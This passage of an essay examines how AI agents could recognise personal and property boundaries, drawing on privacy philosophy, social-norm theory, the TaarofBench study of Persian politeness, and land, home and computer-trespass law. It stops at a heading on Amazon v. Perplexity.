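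Thomson says that a snoop who uses an X-ray machine to see a picture in my safe violates my privacy because I own the picture. Scanlon replies that the snoop still seems to violate my privacy if I borrowed the picture and the safe belongs to someone else, such as a hotel. Scanlon also thinks that someone who peers through a bathroom window hoping to see a person there violates that person's privacy even if the room is empty. The peeper learns almost nothing, so a measure of leaked information like Critch's would be close to zero. The salary question also fits Thomson's scheme badly, since the guest who asks it doesn't touch or look at anything, and the other guest can decline to answer.

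Lever (2011), in *Privacy, Private Property and Collective Property*, finds a further problem in Thomson's use of waivers. Thomson thinks that a couple who argue beside a wide-open window have waived the right not to be overheard. Lever is willing to accept this, but says an open French window is not an invitation for passers-by to step in and read the couple's books. People need to air their rooms without giving up the right to keep strangers out, which matters much more to them than the right not to be overheard. So even if the rights Thomson describes hold everywhere, an AI would need to know a good deal about how people live to tell when they have waived one.

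Scanlon thinks people everywhere have reason to want zones free from intrusion, but no particular room or topic is a zone until a convention makes it one. He does not hold the creation view in its purest form, because the interest in being free from intrusion does not depend on convention. James Rachels, who answered both philosophers in *Why privacy is important*, agreed that this interest was the right place to begin, but thought several different interests were at stake.

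### Rules about where information goes

A zone free from observers is little help to people who are always observed. According to the Pomona notes, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, the American lawyers whose 1890 article made the right to privacy famous, lived among servants who saw everything. They wanted to stop private matters from being published. People who live with phones and cameras are in much the same position.

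Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity suits that position better. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that information should move according to the norms of the setting it comes from. A complete norm specifies who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality. A nurse who tells a doctor a patient's test result follows the norms of a clinic, but she violates them if she tells the patient's employer the same result. An AI agent with access to a shared inbox would therefore still need to know, when searching for an appointment, whether the sender wrote to the household or to one spouse, and who will receive the agent's report.

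Nissenbaum favors established norms by default, but she allows a new practice to replace them if it better serves the purposes and values of the setting. A hospital could justify sending records to a new kind of specialist on the grounds that it helps heal patients. An AI would therefore need to learn both the rules a hospital's staff follow and what people think the hospital is for.

### Why a stranger's norm should bind anyone

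A visitor may recognise a local norm and still wonder why it should bind an outsider. Laura Valentini, a political philosopher, answers this in *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), which she summarises in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (2024). She defines a socially constructed norm as a requirement that enough people in a given context publicly accept. To accept a requirement, they must believe in it and robustly intend it to serve as a general standard of behaviour. She calls such intentions commitments. Someone who stops wanting people to queue for the bus when he is at the back has no commitment to queuing.

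Valentini's opponents hold what she calls the deflationary view, that the mere existence of a norm never makes a moral difference. When a norm seems to make one, they can explain it by a familiar principle, such as not endangering people or not free riding on their cooperation. Valentini replies with cases where none of these principles applies. She feels obliged to take off her shoes in a Hindu temple even if they have never touched the street. In *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, she describes a family on a campsite who use their absent neighbours' grill and pots for a feast and put everything back in order, and the neighbours never notice. She thinks the family acted wrongly, though not gravely. She doubts that natural property rights can explain why, because a norm allowing harmless use of other people's things would be morally just as acceptable.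 She concludes that what they did was wrong because the local norm forbids it.

Ripstein's nap example and Valentini's barbecue example describe nearly the same case, but the two philosophers explain it differently. For Ripstein, the intruder overrides the owner's authority over her own things, and public law makes that authority definite. For Valentini, the campers disregard what people there are committed to. The Swedish right to walk across private land resembles the permissive norm she imagines, and on her account someone who uses it doesn't disrespect anyone.

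She bases the obligation on what she calls agency respect, which is respect for people in light of how they direct their own lives. People have an obligation to respect one another's commitments, though other considerations can override it, and it arises only under three conditions:

- The commitment is authentic. People who hold a norm because of coercion or brainwashing, and who would feel alienated from it on reflection, do not create the obligation.
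- The commitment is morally permissible.
- Respecting it does not cost the other person too much.

The more central a commitment is to someone's sense of self, the stronger the obligation to respect it. A visitor therefore has more reason to respect a worshipper's rule about shoes than a football fan's rule about scarves.

These conditions leave a lot to judgement. Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts both that people have a duty to honour others' convictions and that Valentini's conditions are informative. Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, objects that the requirements Valentini derives are far weaker than the duty most people feel to obey the law. One of her own examples partly supports his objection. Her father-in-law stopped at a red light in a German village late at night with nobody in sight, and she expects many Germans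 to approve and most southern Italians to see nothing wrong in driving on. This weakness matters less for etiquette, since a rule about shoes can be worth following even if any serious reason would outweigh it.

Valentini's definition would also make norms hard for a machine to detect. She allows that everyone in a town might queue only because each person wrongly thinks the others believe in it. The town would then have no real norm, although an observer would see queues and annoyed looks at anyone who pushed in. To know whether a norm binds in her sense, an AI would have to learn what people think of it as well as what they do.

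### Fitting in without agreeing

Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a different target for AI in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They suggest people mostly decide how to act by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this, and answer from patterns in what others do, encourage and punish. Appropriate behaviour therefore varies with the place, the occasion and the person's role. An AI that talks to a grieving customer as it would to a comedy writer has misjudged the situation, whatever its values.

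Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, argue against the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would end up with the same ethics. They treat the axiom as optional, much as mathematicians can choose whether to assume that parallel lines never meet, and do without it. They therefore expect disagreement to be permanent and look for ways to manage it. In place of aligning AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?" They recommend grounding AI behaviour in its context, letting communities customise it, adapting it continually, and spreading its governance over many centres.

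Leibo and colleagues' view directly challenges Critch and davidad, who both expect very different minds to agree on some principles. Leibo and colleagues cite moral disagreements that persist when people have more education, information and time to think. This evidence does not settle the matter, because the axiom they dispute concerns ideal conditions, which no study has created. A short rule against killing and poisoning also requires agreement only on those acts, and surveys suggest that societies largely agree about the gravest wrongs.

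Their more troubling argument is that, from inside one culture, it is hard to tell which principles many cultures accept and which are peculiar to one's own. People learn both kinds in the same vocabulary and meet the same disapproval for breaking them. An engineer writing a supposedly norm-independent rule faces the same difficulty. Critch may have mistaken a local norm for a widely shared one because it felt natural to him to list a fence beside a cell membrane. Comparing societies can expose such mistakes, but introspection probably can't.

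Hadfield wants AI systems to have what she calls normative competence. A person entering an unfamiliar community could work out its rules by observation, without bringing a list of them. Hadfield wants AI to learn the same way, paying special attention to what people punish and to the sources they consult when deciding what to punish, such as elders or a supreme court. In her 2025 talk, she described early experiments on whether AI agents that attend to punishment are better at joining an established group, including whether they learn rules that have no apparent purpose.

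### What pointless rules are good for

Hadfield had already written about such rules with Hadfield-Menell and Andrus in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019). They call a rule important if a person who obeys it directly benefits someone else, and silly if not. Their main example comes from ethnographers who lived with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. An AI that learned arrow-making by working out what each step contributes to the arrow's flight would drop much of this. But one man makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise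 with the village.

To see what silly rules might do for a group, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled one whose members keep meeting in random pairs. At each meeting one member is a potential victim and the other a bystander, while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. The outsider complies if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. Under an important rule, the victim gains from compliance and loses from a violation. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers pay a small cost at each meeting to signal that they will punish. Nobody knows how many punishers the group contains, so each member keeps count. Someone who has counted $\alpha$ punishers and $\beta$ non-punishers, starting from an initial guess, estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as

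$$p=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Members leave for good when staying no longer seems worth the risk.

Silly rules add meetings to the model without replacing any important ones. If *d* is the share of meetings that silly rules govern, and $\gamma$ is the weight members give to each next meeting relative to the present one, the model adjusts that weight to

$$\gamma_d = 1-(1-d)(1-\gamma)$$

This keeps the total expected value of the important meetings the same. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that important meetings count for about ten in all. If nine meetings in ten are silly, $\gamma_d$ is 0.99, and a member can expect about a hundred meetings, ten of them important. The other ninety put no victim at risk, but members learn as much from them about who punishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling does not reduce members' rewards, members gain less and less from being told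 the true share of punishers as *d* approaches 1, because they can already learn it from the silly rules.

They then simulated a thousand groups at each setting. When signalling was relatively burdensome, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed. When the burden was small enough, those groups did better than others. They kept more members after a false scare about enforcement and broke up faster when enforcement really had fallen too low for membership to be worthwhile.

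This gives an AI a reason to respect rules whose point it can't see. A robot that rolls into the temple on spotless wheels leaves no dirt, but the worshippers see it break a rule and may see nobody object. They could reasonably wonder whether people still enforce the other rules. But the model has a large omission. It doesn't count the burden on outsiders who obey the rules, because they are not members of the group. One of the paper's examples of a silly rule is a requirement to cover one's head in public, which can be a greater burden for some people than for others.

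### The charge of relativism

One objection to the view that norms create boundaries is that enslaved people would seem to have none in a society that accepts slavery. Valentini answers that accepting a norm never makes it morally valid. A slave society's rules fail her test of permissibility, and an enslaved person's coerced acceptance of them would fail her test of authenticity. This reply works, but it depends on moral principles from outside the norms, such as treating people as free and equal. Valentini assumes her readers accept these principles and takes no side on where they come from. So in her version of the creation view, local norms determine what counts as disrespecting someone's things or temple, while the duty of respect itself holds everywhere. Roman law combined the two similarly, punishing insults but using the customs of the city to determine what was insulting.

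Leibo and colleagues can't answer in quite this way, because they do not want to assume any timeless values. They deny that "anything goes" and say that diverse societies rely on widely held procedural norms and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They defend these norms as historical products that keep coexistence from breaking down. A designer could accept this defense as a reason to build the prohibitions into an AI. But it would not persuade a government that had no wish to coexist with a minority, and it makes the minority's complaint depend on which norms happen to keep the peace.

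Hadfield uses "normative" to describe only a system for labelling acts as acceptable or unacceptable, so her view makes a weaker moral claim than it may seem to. An AI can predict the labels correctly without endorsing them. She argues that such systems evolved because groups with stable and adaptable rules prosper, but this does not imply that the rules are decent, since slave-owning societies have lasted for centuries. Farrall favours pluralism, in which people from different cultures look for common ground through dialogue without needing identical ideas of privacy.

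The outline view seems less vulnerable to the charge, since an enslaved person has the same interest in controlling access to her body as anyone else. But Altman's finding is that every society regulates privacy, and a society can do that while giving most of the control to a few people. Kant's argument is a better defense because it starts from an equal right, a moral premise that no ethnographic survey could establish.

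### Two strangers in a hut

Suppose two travellers shelter in an abandoned hut on a mountain pass, beyond the reach of any working government. They share no language and know nothing of each other's customs. One falls asleep with her pack and a small stove beside her. The other needs to melt snow for drinking water, and asks the AI on his phone whether he may use the stove. All of these accounts rule out hitting her to get it, but they differ on why he should leave the stove alone.

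Under the outline view, the AI can assume that the sleeping woman controls access to herself and her things in some way, though it doesn't know how. It should treat the stove as off limits to its user, look for signs such as how she has placed her pack, and suggest that he wake her. In Kant's version, her claim to the stove is only provisional, and the man has no more authority than she has to decide what that claim covers. The two of them should therefore agree on a rule for the night, and an AI that simply ruled in the man's favour would be giving him authority he lacks.

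Under the creation view, there may be no norm for him to break. Valentini takes the context of a norm as given, and two people with nothing in common hardly form such a context. But she requires respect for people's commitments whether or not they have become norms. If the woman never lets others touch what she cooks with, he has some obligation to respect that unless it would burden him too much, as it might if he is thirsty. On Scanlon's view, both have a reason to establish a zone, since neither can sleep well while keeping watch. Leibo and colleagues would have the AI help them negotiate. Hadfield's AI would have to ask, because it has no punishment to observe and no authority to consult. She notes that a graphic designer with an ambiguous commission would do the same.

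All of this supports waking the woman and gesturing at the stove. The two views differ if she is ill and will not wake. An AI that follows the outline view must assume that her silence leaves the boundary closed, so the man needs a strong reason to cross it and owes her an explanation afterwards. An AI that follows the creation view would start with no boundary and weigh his thirst against her fuel and whatever he can guess of her commitments. Altman's cases favour treating the stove as closed, because even the societies that seemed to have no privacy had ways of keeping others out. The woman is therefore much more likely to have a boundary the man can't see than to have none.

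## Asking the person instead of learning the culture

Whichever theory the AI in the mountain hut followed, its best advice was to wake the woman and ask her. A third view, the consent view, makes asking the general method. On this view, an AI owes respect to a particular person and not to her culture, so it should do what she permits, refrain from what she refuses, and ask when it doesn't know. Local norms can help it guess her answer, but the guess no longer matters once she gives one.

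There are good reasons for this view, because people in the same society set very different limits. In *Benign Boundary Violations*, Duncan Sabien lists things he enjoys, such as a housemate taking twenty dollars from his desk to pay for a pizza, or his fiancé pushing him into a pool fully clothed. He expects most people would side with him if he complained about any of them. An AI that had learned American norms perfectly would therefore protect him from things he likes. Other people are hurt by ordinary behaviour and are often told that they are overreacting. Sabien treats an explicit refusal as a clear limit. Ruffling a colleague's hair may be a small mistake, but doing it again after the colleague says "I do not like that" is a much more serious offence.

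Guessing from nationality also produces stereotypes. Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, had AI models act out social scenes set in Iran. In one, a woman offers a co-worker some of her lunch. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing the co-worker, declined on the grounds that sharing food would be inappropriate, "especially given our genders". The scene tested a custom that has nothing to do with gender. Sadr and colleagues recommend letting users control how a system adapts to them, so that it doesn't have to assume anything from their background.

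Even a correct guess about what a person wants leaves her out of a decision that was hers to make. In Ripstein's example, someone who naps in your bed without asking while you are out has made that decision for you, even if he is right that you wouldn't have minded.

### Refusals that mean "offer again"

Asking is difficult because people say yes and no in ways that depend on local convention. Persian speakers have an elaborate system of ritual politeness called taarof, in which people often don't mean what they say. Koutlaki (2002), in *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*, drew on interviews and on recordings of about sixty people at dinners, on visits and in shops. She found that a guest must refuse any offer at least once, and often several times, while the host insists. Some guests leave the table half-hungry because nobody insisted enough. The host may ask "are you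 doing taarof?" to check whether a refusal is real.

An AI that took the first answer literally would make a mistake that Americans already make. In the Los Angeles Times' *In the Persian world of 'ta'arof'* (2015), William Beeman, who wrote a book on language and status in Iran, describes an American offering tea to an Iranian guest. The guest says no, the American says "OK", and the guest goes without tea he wanted. The *enryo* that held back Japanese students in American homes can cause the same problem. According to an informant in the James T. Callow Folklore Archive, it obliges a guest to refuse another cake even if he badly wants it.

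Permission can be just as unreliable. In one of Koutlaki's recordings, from the Central Bazaar in Tehran, a shopkeeper refuses payment eight times and swears by God that he is speaking "without taarof". He then names a price and takes the money, less a discount. A shopping agent that took him at his word would have recorded his sworn permission and left without paying, although he expected payment.

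Sadr and colleagues built a benchmark, TaarofBench, to test whether AI models can handle this custom. It contains 450 role-play scenes. Each gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening line, and the model has to reply in character. In about 70 per cent of the scenes, Persian custom requires taarof. In the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee has brought a traditional tea for everyone at a meeting and the chief executive would seem disrespectful if she declined it. Another model, GPT-4, judged whether each reply matched the expected behaviour. Its verdicts agreed with human ones on 94 per cent of a sample of fifty. Thirty-three people also answered thirty of the scenes, which gives a human comparison:

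| Who answered | Correct when custom required taarof | Correct when taarof was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five AI models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| 11 native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 11 heritage speakers, who have Persian as a family language | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| 11 non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models did about as well as foreigners. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of the replies from Meta's Llama 3 as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent of its replies met Persian expectations. The models could also do better than their English answers showed. When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenes into Persian, the score of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English scenes made little difference to the larger models' results, which suggests that they had hardly been using that information.

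Sadr and colleagues trained the small version of Llama 3 on 532 examples, using a method that shows a model better and worse replies to the same scene. Its score on unseen scenes that required taarof rose from 37.2 to 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' score. Simply training a model on more Persian text seems to help much less. A version of Llama 3 that its developers had trained this way scored 40.7 per cent, no better than the original. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) reports a decline in a related pair of small models. The original correctly rejected 73 per cent of descriptions of people breaking Persian customs, and the version with extra Persian training rejected only 30 per cent.

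The five models in TaarofBench date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the result is weak evidence about today's models, though it is good evidence about those it tested. The October survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites it as a clear demonstration that AI systems default to the directness of English speakers.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that the benchmark covers one very particular kind of interaction in one culture. A more serious limitation for the consent view is that the scores provide little evidence of how well a model can tell a ritual refusal from a real one. Most of the scenes test whether a model can perform taarof itself, and only about a quarter test whether it recognises someone else's. Each scene also ends after one reply, although Iranians find out whether a refusal is real mainly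 by offering again.

The human results also give the consent view some support. Native speakers departed from the expected reply almost one time in five, and heritage speakers two times in five. The Los Angeles Times reports that the practice is much weaker among the American-born children of Iranian immigrants. A system that treated every Iranian's first refusal as ritual would keep offering tea to some people who didn't want it.

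In one scene, a guest who is full has declined chocolate a couple of times, and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." A non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" According to Sadr and colleagues, the guest should accept a piece out of respect, even if he doesn't intend to eat it. So although the custom seems to conflict directly with consent here, it governs what the guest says and takes, and still lets him decide what he eats. A robot waiter could follow the custom and leave the chocolate on his plate.

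An AI can also miss a real refusal because of how it is phrased. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that when AI models refused harmful requests in Persian, they often began with an explanation or suggested a lawful alternative, and sometimes never stated a refusal. An AI judge failed to detect the refusals unless they came at the start. These refusals came from AI models, but an AI could also miss a person's refusal if it were similarly indirect.

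### When asking offends

Asking has a cost even when the answer is clear. The best-known account of that cost comes from Brown and Levinson (1978), in *Universals in language usage*, who studied three unrelated languages in detail and proposed a universal model of politeness. They start from "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Negative face is the wish to act unimpeded and be left undisturbed, and positive face is the wish for others to approve of what one wants. A request threatens negative face because it puts pressure on the hearer, and so people soften it with phrases like "I don't suppose you could". The theory adds up the seriousness of an act *x* as follows:

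$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $D(S,H)$ is the social distance between speaker and hearer, $P(H,S)$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how much the act counts as an imposition in that culture. A household robot that asks before opening each drawer imposes on its owner every time. Even in this universal model, how much it imposes depends on $R_x$, which the robot would have to learn from the local culture.

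Critics think the theory is culturally narrow. Nwoye (1992), in *Linguistic politeness and socio-cultural variations of the notion of face*, argues that the Igbo of Nigeria see many supposed impositions differently. According to Koutlaki's summary, they routinely exchange food, help and loans of tools, and neither side feels a request for them as an imposition. Setting $R_x$ close to zero could accommodate this. Koutlaki's own objection is harder to accommodate. Brown and Levinson class an offer as a threat because it pushes the hearer towards a debt, but she finds that Persian offers raise the standing of both people, which a formula that only adds up threats cannot represent. Some scholars of Japanese have defended the theory against similar criticism, arguing that its terms for power and distance can explain Japanese honorifics.

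If the critics are right, an AI can offend by asking too little as well as too much. Iranians have a disparaging phrase, roughly "a dry and empty taarof", for an offer made only once, and a robot host that asked once and accepted the answer would be making that kind of offer. Where neighbours lend tools freely, elaborate requests for permission could plausibly seem cold. Sabien describes a friend who goes to hug him during a crisis, then stops to ask whether he wants a hug. The question turns a gift into a decision that he has to put into words. He adds that some people express themselves badly under stress, so a rule that permission must be verbal tends to exclude them. He thinks people should take these drawbacks into account, but he doesn't conclude that they outweigh the benefits of asking.

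### People whom nobody can ask

Sabien's rule that the recipient judges a crossing doesn't help when the recipient can't be asked. AI agents will often be in that position, because their actions affect people other than the user who aren't present. An assistant looking for an appointment in a shared inbox can't ask the user's husband about each message without repeatedly interrupting him. A delivery robot can't get permission from everyone who walks past its camera. Infants and unconscious patients can't answer at all, and societies differ over who may answer for them, for example over family consent to medical treatment.

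An AI also has to know whom to ask, and people within one country can disagree about who owns a thing. Asking the wrong person may give them a veto they have no right to. This would happen if a hiker's AI asked a Swedish landowner whether she could cross his meadow, since Sweden's right of public access generally lets people walk across private land.

In these cases the AI has to estimate what the absent person would say, and the local norm is usually the best evidence. Sabien relies on norms in the same way, welcoming pranks from friends who know him but expecting strangers to stay within convention. Telling an AI to treat silence as refusal instead would be sensible when deciding whether to read the husband's messages, but could be fatal for someone lying unconscious in the road.

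### What a machine can say for itself

Defenders of the consent view can reply that an AI is in a better position than a house guest. It can explain that it is a machine and doesn't know the customs, and ask for a literal answer. People don't need to worry about hurting its feelings, so they might drop the ritual. TaarofBench doesn't test whether they would, because the models in it played human beings.

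Koutlaki's recordings give some reason to doubt that asking works, since plain speaking has become part of taarof. She notes that telling a guest not to do taarof is another way of doing it. In one conversation, a hostess asks a departing guest whether his refusal is taarof. He says of course not and mentions his sore throat, and she offers him a banana.

A better approach is to treat offering differently from acting. A robot can offer tea three times without crossing anyone's boundary, but it crosses one if it takes goods because of a polite phrase. So it could offer small things again after a refusal, and be slow to accept permission that benefits itself or its user. A robot that did this would have given Beeman's guest his tea and paid the shopkeeper, even if it knew almost nothing about Iran. It would still have to know when to stop, because some of Koutlaki's informants found insistent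 hosts tiresome. It should not ask twice for anything involving the body, since repeated requests for sex or an unwanted touch are themselves a form of pressure.

Asking is probably enough when the AI is dealing with its own user, the stakes are low and the user has time to answer. The user can settle some questions in advance, such as by telling the AI that her first no is always final. Asking works less well when the AI speaks for somebody. An AI that writes to an Iranian landlord in a tenant's name can't excuse its bluntness by saying it is an outsider, because the landlord will blame the tenant.

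### Points in dispute

The consent view, the norm-independent rule and the two views of local norms disagree on four points:

1. **Whether anyone can identify a crossing without norms.** Critch thinks an observer can, at least roughly, by measuring how influence flows. On the creation view there is nothing to find until people accept a norm. The consent view relies on the holder's word, but taarof shows that an AI may need the norm to understand the word.
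2. **How large and how orderly the differences are.** If societies agree about the gravest wrongs and differ elsewhere along a few regular lines, an AI could manage with some defaults and a few adjustments. If the differences are as arbitrary as the Awá rules about arrows, it would have to learn each place separately.
3. **Whether AI can learn them.** Hadfield's proposal depends on machines that can pick up a community's rules by observation. The consent view needs less knowledge, though still enough to recognise a refusal. The gains on TaarofBench came from labelled examples of one well-documented custom, which is much easier than learning from watching people.
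4. **Whose norms count.** The person affected, the user, the local community and the state may all want different things. The consent view favours the person affected. Valentini gives weight to the community's norms within moral limits, and a norm-independent rule is meant to avoid choosing among them.

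## Entering land, homes and computers

Entry ought to be the easiest boundary crossing to identify without knowing any norms, because anyone can see whether a person has walked onto land. Legislators and judges have also written down what they think makes an entry wrongful. If a physical description were enough to identify a wrongful entry, their rules would depend only on what a camera could record, such as where someone went and what they damaged.

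### Walking, camping and hauling a house

Norway's Outdoor Recreation Act of 1957 lets anyone walk over uncultivated land all year. They may also cross farm fields that are frozen or under snow, except between 30 April and 14 October. Tents must be at least 150 metres from the nearest inhabited house or cabin. A robot that could track the date and measure temperature and distance could follow most of these rules once someone had given it the numbers. But it would need different rules in Denmark, where walkers in private woods generally must stay on roads and paths and leave by sunset.

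Scotland relies on judgement rather than a fixed distance from houses like Norway's. The Land Reform (Scotland) Act 2003 gives everyone a right to be on most land for recreation if they behave responsibly. The right excludes houses and enough of the surrounding ground to give residents reasonable privacy. The amount of ground depends partly on the house. In 2007 a Scottish court let the owner of Kinfauns Castle keep walkers out of the extensive grounds she had fenced, though it would presumably have let the owner of a cottage close off less.

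In *Darwall v Dartmoor National Park Authority* (2025), the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled that camping counts as open-air recreation. A 1985 Act lets the public onto Dartmoor's commons, in south-west England, "on foot and on horseback" for such recreation. Two landowners argued that people could walk and ride there but not pitch a tent. A High Court judge agreed in January 2023. Under his reading, camping there without the owner's permission was trespass. The Court of Appeal reversed him that July. The Supreme Court read "on foot and on horseback" as describing how people may reach the moor, not what they may do there. Across most other open country in England, the general right to roam that Parliament created in 2000 excludes camping.

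Damage isn't a reliable sign of wrongful entry either. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a Wisconsin company had to deliver a mobile home, and the easiest route crossed a snow-covered field belonging to Harvey and Lois Jacque. The Jacques had already lost land to neighbours who acquired it through long use, and they repeatedly refused permission. When the company asked how much money it would take, Harvey Jacque said it was not a question of money. Its workers cleared a path through the snow and hauled the home across anyway. The jury found no real harm and awarded a token dollar, but added 100,000 dollars in punitive damages, which the state's supreme court upheld. The judges reasoned that a right to keep people out means little if anyone willing to pay a small fine can ignore it.

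Custom can also permit people to enter land when the owner has said nothing. *McKee v. Gratz* (1922) concerned mussels taken from private land in Missouri. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that Americans customarily wander, shoot and fish over large unenclosed and uncultivated tracts until the owner forbids it. He concluded that "a license", meaning permission to enter, "may be implied from the habits of the country." This is compatible with the strict North Carolina rule that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, because custom can authorise an entry, but applying the rule then requires knowing the custom.

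American states differ on whether hunters may enter private land when the owner has said nothing. In Texas a hunter needs the owner's consent. In North Dakota private land is open to hunters unless the owner posts it as closed, and Vermont's constitution protects a liberty to hunt on land that is not enclosed. A stripe of purple paint on a tree means "keep out" in Texas and some other states. Since 2021, North Dakota owners have been able to close their land to hunters through an online register, without putting up a sign or other marker. An AI relying on camera images could miss such a closure, and it could not interpret a purple stripe without having learned what it means.

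### Countries where visitors must ask

In these examples, either a stranger may enter without asking or the owner's refusal is final. The anthropologist Fred Myers found a different arrangement among the Pintupi, hunter-gatherers of Australia's Western Desert. Pintupi visitors could hunt and gather on other people's country, and the owners rarely refused them, but the visitors had to ask first. Much of ownership was the right to be asked, because the request acknowledged the owner's connection to the place. Myers's chapter on Pintupi land use, "Always ask", appeared in *Resource managers* (1982), a collection on hunter-gatherers in Australia and North America. He returned to this link between property and identity in *Burning the truck and holding the country* (1990).

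It can be hard to tell who owns a place. A Pintupi person may claim a place because they were conceived or born there, because a parent was, or because a close relative died there, and the claim holds only if others accept it. One person can therefore have claims to several places, and a place can have many owners.

Nancy Williams described a related system among the Yolngu of northern Australia in the same collection. Her title, "A boundary is to cross", reflects the idea that a boundary can mark where people must ask permission without being meant to keep them out. In *Territoriality Among Human Foragers* (1983), Elizabeth Cashdan compared four Bushman groups in southern Africa and found the strongest territorial controls where food was scarcest. She argued that people who live off large, sparse territories can't patrol the edges but can control who joins them, and that newcomers are easy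 to keep track of when they have to present themselves and ask. Four groups are too few to establish the pattern, but her argument helps explain why people would require permission that they almost always grant.

An AI could easily miss this kind of boundary. If it learned from records of who went where, it would see outsiders on everyone's country and nobody turned away, and it might conclude that the land was open to all. Those records would look the same whether or not the visitors had asked permission. Entering without asking is wrong even if the visitor takes and disturbs nothing.

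Australian law has since made some of this asking official. *A survey of property theory and tenure types* explains that a 1992 court decision and the Native Title Act of 1993 allow the common law to recognise Aboriginal rights in land under traditional law and custom. Outsiders generally need a permit to visit Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory. A machine can check for a permit much more easily than it can work out whom to ask, though filling in a form probably conveys less of the acknowledgement that Myers thought mattered.

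### The dwelling

Homes get much more uniform protection than open land. The Swedish, Norwegian and Scottish rights of access all exclude the house, and American norms treat the home quite differently from other private property. Orin Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, contrasts the home with a flower shop on a weekday afternoon. A stranger may peer through the shop's window, try the door and walk in if it is unlocked. The same conduct at a house could bring out the owner with a shotgun. Kerr remarks that a Martian new to Earth would find this difference deeply puzzling, and New York's trespass statute doesn't explain it. The statute forbids entering "unlawfully", which it defines as without being "licensed or privileged" to do so, and leaves those words to common understanding.

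Even at a house, custom permits some approaches. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the US Supreme Court drew on Holmes's remark about the habits of the country in explaining that a visitor may walk up the front path, knock, wait briefly and leave if nobody invites them in. The police had brought a drug-sniffing dog to the porch, and the majority held that custom gives no one permission to do that. The custom would cover a delivery robot at the front door, but not a robot that stands there to map the interior through the windows.

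Protection of the home is old and widespread. The Babylonian Code of Hammurabi prescribed death for breaking into a house. The Book of Exodus excuses a householder who kills a burglar at night, but not after sunrise. The Quran instructs believers to ask permission and greet the residents before entering someone else's house, and to turn back if told to. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) prohibits arbitrary interference with the home. These texts come from states and literate religions, so they are limited evidence about people who live in light shelters and move often. But in *Hunter-Gatherer Territoriality* (1975), Nicolas Peterson described Aboriginal visitors who waited at a distance from a camp until its residents received them, so even a camp without a door seems to have had a boundary that visitors recognized.

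Homes are not closed to outsiders everywhere. In Java, where Altman found that people had privacy without fences, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz reported that outsiders wandered into houses fairly freely during the day and early evening. The law on entering a home also varies. In Japan, entering a residence without good reason carries up to three years in prison, while in Germany the maximum for the basic offence is one year. In England, walking into someone's house is not generally a crime in itself, but the occupier can sue. Squatting in a residential building has been a crime there since 2012.

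An AI could therefore treat any home as off limits until a resident gives permission to enter, and it would rarely wrong anyone. It might seem stiff in a Javanese village, but that is a minor drawback. It would still need to know how residents give permission and how far beyond the walls the home extends.

### Computers and the login screen

AI agents enter computers far more often than land. The main American law against unauthorised entry to computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and all fifty states have similar laws. These laws leave much unclear, because the federal Act does not define entering "without authorization". Kerr collects cases whose outcome depended on what the phrase meant. In one, an employee used his work computer for personal reasons against company rules. In another, a court held that a company had violated the Act by continuing to collect listings from the advertising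 site Craigslist after Craigslist sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address.

Kerr argues that authorisation rests on trespass norms, which are shared understandings of what counts as invading someone's private space. On land, people use these norms to judge what kind of place they are looking at, which ways in are allowed and in what circumstances. Customers may enter a shop by the front door during opening hours, but they may not enter a back room marked "Employees Only". People have not had time to settle such norms online, so Kerr wants judges to choose the best rules as a matter of policy and expects norms to form around their decisions.

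His proposed rule depends on authentication, in which a computer checks who someone is. Entry is unauthorised when the owner requires this check and the person entering is neither the user who passed it nor that user's agent. Anyone may visit a website without this check. Hidden addresses and blocks on particular internet addresses are only "speed bumps", so the Craigslist decision looks wrong on this view.

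Kerr's rule is attractively simple for an AI, which can recognise a request for a password in any country. But it leaves room for dispute about who counts as the user's agent. He thinks the lawfulness of using a shared password depends on whether the borrower intentionally goes beyond what the account holder allowed. Someone given a password to pay an electricity bill would exceed that permission by reading the account holder's letters, even though the same password gives access to both. His rule also departs from the norm for shops, where a customer has to leave when the owner says so, because he would let a web visitor who is merely blocked find another way to a public page.

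### Amazon v. Perplexity

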